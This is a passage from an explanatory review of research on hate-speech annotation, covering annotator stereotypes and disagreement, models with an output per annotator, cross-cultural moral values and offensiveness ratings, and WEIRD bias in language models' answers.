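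This result has other problems. The standard error printed for the coefficient is 0.001, while the one for warmth in the same model is 0.050, which suggests a misprint or a fault in the fitting. The printed formula for a participant's disagreement counts the people who *agreed* with that participant. This is presumably a slip in the text, because otherwise the finding would be the reverse of the paper's conclusion. When the team included all 1,228 participants, the coefficient shrank to −0.17, or 16% lower odds per point. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

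### Stereotypes in the corpus and the classifiers

The second study examined the Gab corpus and measured stereotypes in language rather than those held by annotators. Using word vectors trained on Wikipedia, the team calculated the average cosine similarity between the word for each group and the words in each of two published lists, one of 192 words for competence and one of 184 for warmth. "Man" scored highest for competence, at 0.22, and "elder" scored highest for warmth, at 0.19.

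The corpus has 5,535 posts that mention at least one of the groups. Annotators disagreed less about posts on groups whose names scored higher for warmth or competence. Competence scores ran only from −0.03 to 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The coefficient for competence is −5.27, which means that an increase of one standard deviation lowers the odds of disagreement by about 19%.

In the majority votes, however, posts about groups with higher competence scores were less likely to count as hateful, the opposite of the pattern in the survey labels. Davani and colleagues offer two explanations. The corpus's annotators were psychology undergraduates, mostly young and liberal, who had studied the coding manual and passed a test on about thirty messages. They may therefore have been more alert to attacks on the usual targets. The survey also used seven posts for every group, whereas Gab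 users attack some groups far more than others.

If the second explanation is right, the annotators may not have been biased. Accurate labels would show the same pattern if Gab's users mostly attack groups with low competence scores. The pattern in disagreement could also arise without bias, since annotators can easily agree about posts on a group that hardly anyone attacks.

For the third study, the team trained three kinds of classifier on the majority votes: BERT, the closely related RoBERTa, and a simpler support vector machine that uses word frequencies. They trained each one 100 times on a random 80% of the corpus and tested it on the rest. BERT and RoBERTa each had an average F1 score of 48%, and the support vector machine averaged 35%. BERT had scored 68% in the 2020 paper, but nearly a quarter of the posts in that test were hateful, which makes high precision easier to reach.

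All three classifiers produced more false positives for groups whose names scored low on warmth and competence. The coefficients for competence were −0.23 for BERT, −0.15 for RoBERTa and −0.09 for the support vector machine. False negatives, hateful posts that the classifier missed, showed no consistent pattern. The preprint, which tested only BERT, had found more of them for groups with low competence scores. In the journal version, RoBERTa produced slightly more false negatives for groups with high scores.

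BERT's false positive ratio also varied greatly between groups, from 0.03 for "Buddhist" to 1.00 for "bisexual". Some of these extremes may come from very few posts. Each post was in the test portion in about 20 of the 100 rounds, so the 13 predictions for "non-binary", the rarest term, probably all concern one post. Because posts were tested repeatedly, the very small p-values also overstate how certain the results are.

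These studies support the claim that classifiers more often wrongly label posts as hateful when they mention groups with low scores. They are weaker evidence that annotators' stereotypes are the cause. BERT was trained on a vast amount of text before it was trained on any labels, and may have learned the same associations as the Wikipedia vectors. Groups that Gab users often attack also appear in more of the hateful training examples, which encourages the shortcut that the 2020 penalty was meant to prevent. To separate these causes, researchers could train identical classifiers on labels from people with different stereotypes and compare the errors. Davani and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators from more varied backgrounds and building models that learn from disagreement.

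### Moderation models in 2025 and 2026

Platforms have begun to replace classifiers like these with large language models that follow a written policy. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight such systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have partly reclaimed. None reliably matched community members' judgements, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge than neutral words such as "Muslim", because even a human reader may need to know who is speaking.

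In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measured false alarms more broadly, on seven sets of texts that include harmless mentions of social groups. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% but missed 54% of the harmful ones, while GPT-5.4 mini also flagged 10% and missed 19%. Models built for moderation generally raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose ones. These averages cover many kinds of content, so they don't isolate the effect of group identifiers. The models tested are also smaller or older than the best ones now available. In one harmless item, a person discloses something about themselves, and both Llama and Mistral-7B flagged it.

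*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, also cites research in which toxicity detectors on civic platforms treated content about minority groups inconsistently. Some current systems are therefore probably still over-sensitive to group identifiers, but the degree likely varies a lot between models.

Researchers still use the Gab corpus, mainly because it preserves each annotator's labels. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses it to test whether a model can predict what percentage of annotators will call a post hateful. Its instructions to the model define hate speech to include vulgar language, which is broader than the two labels Kennedy and colleagues combined. *Co-DETECT* (2025), a paper on finding difficult cases in text classification, also lists the corpus among its datasets.

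It is unclear how widely researchers still use the penalty. Applying it requires control over a model's training, which a platform does not have when it sends posts and a written policy to a commercial language model. The penalty also slows training. On the original team's hardware, one pass through the data took 19 minutes with the penalty and five without.

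## Differences between annotators and between cultures, 2021 to 2026

### A separate output for each annotator

The stereotype studies trained their classifiers on majority votes. While a doctoral student at USC, Davani worked with two Google researchers on a classifier that learns from every annotator's labels and takes a vote only at the end. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, argue that a majority vote overrides annotators whose experience is rare in the group and makes the labels inconsistent. Suppose two posts contain the same insult. Two of the three people who read the first post find the insult hateful, but only one of the three who read the second does. The first post is then labeled hateful in the training data and the second is labeled not hateful, only because different people read them.

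In their model, BERT turns a post into a list of 768 numbers, which serves all the annotators. Each of the Gab corpus's 18 annotators then has a separate output layer, a small set of weights that turns those numbers into a prediction of that person's label. If annotators 2, 7 and 11 labelled a post, training compares those three outputs with the three labels and adds up the errors:

loss for a post = Σ error(prediction for annotator j, label from annotator j)

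The sum covers only the people who labelled the post. The other 15 outputs still benefit, because each error also adjusts the shared part of the network. For a new post, each of the 18 outputs predicts a label, and the model uses the majority label.

The team compared this design with an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels and with 18 separate BERT models, one per annotator. The table gives their scores against the human majority as percentages.

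| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.53 | 68.78 | 57.32 | 20.5 |
| 18 separate models | 63.98 | 46.09 | 53.54 | 158.4 |
| Shared BERT, 18 outputs | 59.03 | 59.98 | 59.49 | 22.3 |

The shared model improved F1 by about two points and took less than two extra minutes to train. The separate models did worse, probably because each learned from only one person's labels.

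The shared model also makes different errors from the majority-trained classifier. The two disagreed on 1,945 posts. In 58% of these cases, the shared model correctly passed a harmless post that the classifier had flagged, often one containing a slur or the name of a social group. In 22%, it missed a hateful post that the classifier had caught. For example, every annotator had labelled as hateful a post declaring it OK to be a Nazi, but only 8 of the 18 outputs classed it that way. A platform that cares most about catching hate speech might therefore prefer the older method.

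Having 18 predictions also gives a measure of how contentious a post is. Davani and colleagues use the variance of the labels:

disagreement = (number of "hateful" labels × number of "harmless" labels) / (total labels)²

If annotators split two to one on a post, its disagreement score is 2 × 1 / 3² = 2/9, or 0.22. A unanimous post scores 0, and an even split scores 0.25, the maximum. When the same formula was applied to the model's 18 predictions for each post, the scores averaged 0.05 when the model was right and 0.17 when it was wrong, so a platform could send high-scoring posts to a human moderator. These scores tracked the annotators' disagreements better than two standard ways of estimating a classifier's uncertainty. The team also trained a single BERT model to predict disagreement directly, and it did about as well, so separate outputs are not essential for this purpose.

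The method was less successful on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit posts in which 82 people had labelled emotions. It beat majority training on only two of six emotions, joy and sadness. Twenty-nine annotators had supplied fewer than 1,000 training labels each, and six of those fewer than 100. Since only 1.6% of labels were positive for fear, someone with 100 labels would have marked fear about twice, far too few to learn from. When the team kept only the 53 most active annotators, the method did better than majority training on four of the six emotions, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs.

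The model therefore needs many labels from each person, and an identifier that links those labels. Many datasets provide only the majority label or a percentage, and one that Davani and colleagues mention had more than 8,000 annotators. The model also cannot predict the view of someone who has never labelled anything. Because each output is in effect a profile of one person's prejudices, the team warns that a small group of annotators may need protection from being identified.

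Others had made parts of the argument before. Cecilia Ovesdotter Alm wrote in 2011 that subjective tasks have no single true answer, and that researchers should model people's different interpretations. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty showed in 2013 that disagreement can reflect ambiguity in the text. That same year, Trevor Cohn and Lucia Specia used an older statistical method in machine translation to treat predicting each annotator's judgments as a separate but related task. Davani and colleagues applied this approach to a pre-trained language model and showed that it added little training time.

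### Grouping annotators who agree

Davani and colleagues had suggested that datasets with many annotators could have one output per group of like-minded people. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues developed this idea in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) and tested it on 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of them African. They measure how often each pair of annotators agrees on the posts both have labelled, usually with a form of kappa, and subtract the result from 1 to get a distance, so two people with a kappa of 0.6 are 0.4 apart. A clustering algorithm then sorts the annotators into groups, usually three. Each group votes on a label for each post, and the 2021 model has one output per group instead of one per annotator.

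Clustering made a difference in 15 of the datasets, because in the others each annotator already counted as a group. With a shared encoder, grouping annotators worked better than treating them individually in 11 of the 15. On the Gab corpus, the macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts, rose from 71.9 to 73.6. The lower figure comes from another team's 2024 paper, so small differences in set-up could explain part of the gain.

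Their comparison with majority voting is less reliable. The majority-trained classifier scored only 47.4 on Gab. About 90.6% of the posts in that data are harmless, so a program that never flagged anything would have a precision of 0.906 and a recall of 1 on harmless posts:

F1 on harmless posts = 2 × 0.906 × 1 / (0.906 + 1) = 0.95

macro F1 = (0.95 + 0) / 2 = 0.475

The baseline had probably learned almost nothing, whereas the 2021 classifier trained on majority votes found 69% of the hateful posts in the same corpus. The 26-point lead over majority voting is therefore weak evidence about the effect of clustering.

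Belay and colleagues also argue that clustering saves computing power, because modelling individuals requires a full model for each of them. This is true of separate models, but the shared encoder had already removed most of that extra computation. A better reason to use groups is that each output gets more labels to learn from. However, labels within each group are again decided by majority vote, so an annotator who agrees with nobody will usually be outvoted.

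### Why fairness became two concerns

Clustering annotators by agreement identifies those who label alike but does not explain why. The laboratory's psychologists had long treated moral values as one possible reason, and in 2023 they published a new way to measure those values.

Researchers had used the original 30-question Moral Foundations Questionnaire in hundreds of studies, but it worked poorly across cultures. Comparing countries requires measurement invariance, which means that people with equally strong concerns give similar answers wherever they live. Without it, a difference in scores might come from translation or from local habits in answering surveys. In 2020, Iurino and Saucier concluded in *Testing Measurement Invariance of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire Across 27 Countries* that a short form of the questionnaire lacked this property. The laboratory had a similar problem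 in Iran, where Atari, Dehghani and Jesse Graham found that they could not compare scores directly with American ones.

Doğruyol and colleagues (2019) reached a different conclusion in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory*. They tested the short form in 30 societies and found support for the five concerns in both WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and other cultures. But the strength of the link between individual questions and the concerns differed between the two kinds of culture. The five categories could therefore be widespread even if average scores are hard to compare.

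*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) replaced the questionnaire and split fairness into equality and proportionality, a distinction the Reddit corpus also uses. Critics had complained that the theory neglected equality, and other psychologists had shown that people hold two separable beliefs about fair shares. Suppose two workers share a $400 bonus after one has made 30 items and the other 10. Under equality, each gets $200, while under proportionality they get $300 and $100. People can call either division fair, so the new questionnaire measures the two concerns separately. Someone can hold both, for example by supporting merit pay and still wanting a more equal society.

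A single fairness score would also obscure a political difference. According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), conservatives scored higher on proportionality and liberals on equality. UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* still describes proportionality as a bridge between the two sides, because both value it.

The team began with 116 statements and narrowed them down in studies of 3,360 people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. The Iranian sample had 100 people, half the planned number, because sanctions prevented the researchers from paying participants. They then tested the remaining statements on 3,902 people in 19 populations, and ran a last study of 1,410 people in three populations. The final version has 36 statements, six for each concern. Dehghani's CAREER grant paid for part of the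 work.

Across the 25 populations in the project, Atari and colleagues found that equality and proportionality were distinct, and that the connections among the six concerns varied between cultures. The results are tidy partly because the researchers chose the six concerns in advance and dropped statements that did not fit them. The study of 19 populations is stronger evidence than the earlier rounds because it used new respondents, but they were still people with enough education to complete an online survey.

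### Judging offensiveness in 21 countries

Davani, by then at Google, used the laboratory's revised questionnaire in her research on annotators and fairness in NLP. For the dataset described in *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), 4,309 people in 21 countries rated how offensive they found English-language comments and then responded to the questionnaire's 36 statements. The team also used a classifier trained on the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus to choose about 500 of the 4,554 comments for their moral content.

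Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale, and at least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment. Half the comments were likely to divide opinion, and another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. Half the participants saw a definition of extremely offensive language, and the rest relied on their own.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, had already published an analysis of the same data. Participants in Arab countries gave the highest average rating, 1.19, on a scale that evidently runs from 0 to 4. Those in Oceania and in the "Sinosphere", which includes China, averaged 0.80. Average ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions, and the regional differences remained when participants had the same definition.

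However, differences between individual annotators accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. Knowing that an annotator lives in Brazil is therefore little help in predicting how that person will rate a particular comment.

Two moral concerns, care and purity, explained part of the differences between regions, but the effects were small. Someone who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and the same difference on purity corresponded to 0.05 points. A country's average score on either concern did not significantly predict its ratings, although 21 countries are too few to rule out a modest effect. The evidence is also correlational. People answered the questionnaire after rating the comments, and something else, such as religious upbringing, could influence both their answers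 and their ratings.

*D3CODE* also tests whether annotators are better grouped by values than by geography. The team sorted participants into six clusters with similar moral profiles, then divided the agreement within each cluster and each region by its agreement with outsiders. A result above 1 means members agree more with one another than with everyone else. Six of the eight regions scored significantly above 1, with sub-Saharan Africa highest at 1.36. Only one moral cluster did, at 1.46. Another, made up of people who endorsed few of the moral statements, scored 0.75, so its members agreed more with outsiders than with each other. Region was therefore the more dependable grouping, though it explains little about any one person.

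The regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned social groups, as one would expect from the earlier stereotype studies. For instance, a comment blaming feminism for transgender athletes was offensive to majorities in North America and Latin America but not in Western Europe or the Sinosphere. Someone who recruited annotators in only one region would get different training data depending on the region.

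The choice of English limits the findings. All participants reported good English, so the sample leaves out much of the population in many of the countries, and English comments seldom concern local politics or local prejudices. Oddly, people in North America, Oceania and Western Europe were the most likely to say they did not understand a comment, doing so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. Perhaps fluent readers notice more often that a comment lacks context. The team removed these answers before comparing ratings, so the remaining data may hide some differences in how people read the comments.

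### Whose answers language models resemble

Atari applied the same concern about culture to language models after he moved to Harvard. AI researchers often compared their models with "humans", but much of their data about people came from WEIRD countries. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) put World Values Survey questions to OpenAI's GPT and collected 1,000 answers to each. They compared these with answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations, using 262 measures of attitudes to subjects such as religion, trust and politics.

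GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. For the main test, the team calculated how closely GPT's answers tracked each country's average answers across all the questions. They then compared that similarity with the country's cultural distance from the United States:

similarity of country c = correlation(GPT's answers, average answers in c)

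r = correlation(similarity, cultural distance from the United States) = −0.70

The second correlation covers the 49 nations with a published distance score. Squaring it gives 0.49, so cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in how well GPT matched different countries.

Two further tests examined how GPT groups words and how it describes an average person. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in WEIRD countries tend to pair hair with beard because both belong to one category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo because the two are used together. GPT's pairings were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. When the team asked GPT how an average person might complete "I am…", it mostly gave personal traits rather than family or social roles, which is also typical of WEIRD respondents. This comparison is loose because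 the human participants were describing themselves rather than an average person.

Atari and colleagues attribute the pattern to training data that comes mostly from WEIRD populations, though they did not test this. In their results, GPT's similarity to a country correlated at 0.85 with both national income per person and the United Nations' index of human development, more strongly than with cultural distance. Wealth may therefore describe the bias better than Westernness. GPT was also unlike every country on two of the underlying dimensions in the survey data, so it is not a good substitute for Americans even though it is closest to them.

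Later studies mostly support the general finding. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, in *Whose Values Prevail?*, also found a bias towards WEIRD values, but reported that East Asia and Russia were represented relatively well too. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) prompted a multilingual model in different languages and found that its moral judgements changed with the language but still matched WEIRD countries best. The original correlation of −0.70 cannot be assumed to hold for current models, since OpenAI has replaced the GPT of 2023 several times. Atari has kept to his main advice, telling IT Brief Australia in 2026 that people in industry should "be allergic to the term human".

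### Annotation practice by 2026

By 2026, the argument against a single correct label had spread well beyond Davani's papers. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. They criticise researchers for treating disagreement as noise and annotators as interchangeable, and list modelling individual annotators as one way to preserve differences. One of the review's eight authors works at Google Research, so it is not entirely an outside view.

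They argue that changing the model is not enough, because recruitment, instructions and pay shape the labels before any model is trained on them. Paid annotators may give the answer they think a client wants, since an unusual one could lose them work. If they do, a separate output for each annotator would partly reflect that person's guesses about what the client wants.

Munir and colleagues also describe a shift from labelling texts to checking labels suggested by a language model. Checkers tend to accept a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more effort. If the model's judgements resemble those of people in rich Western countries, annotators elsewhere may confirm them, and a dataset with every annotator's label would then understate how much annotators disagree. Researchers could measure this by having some annotators label the same posts without seeing the model's suggestions.
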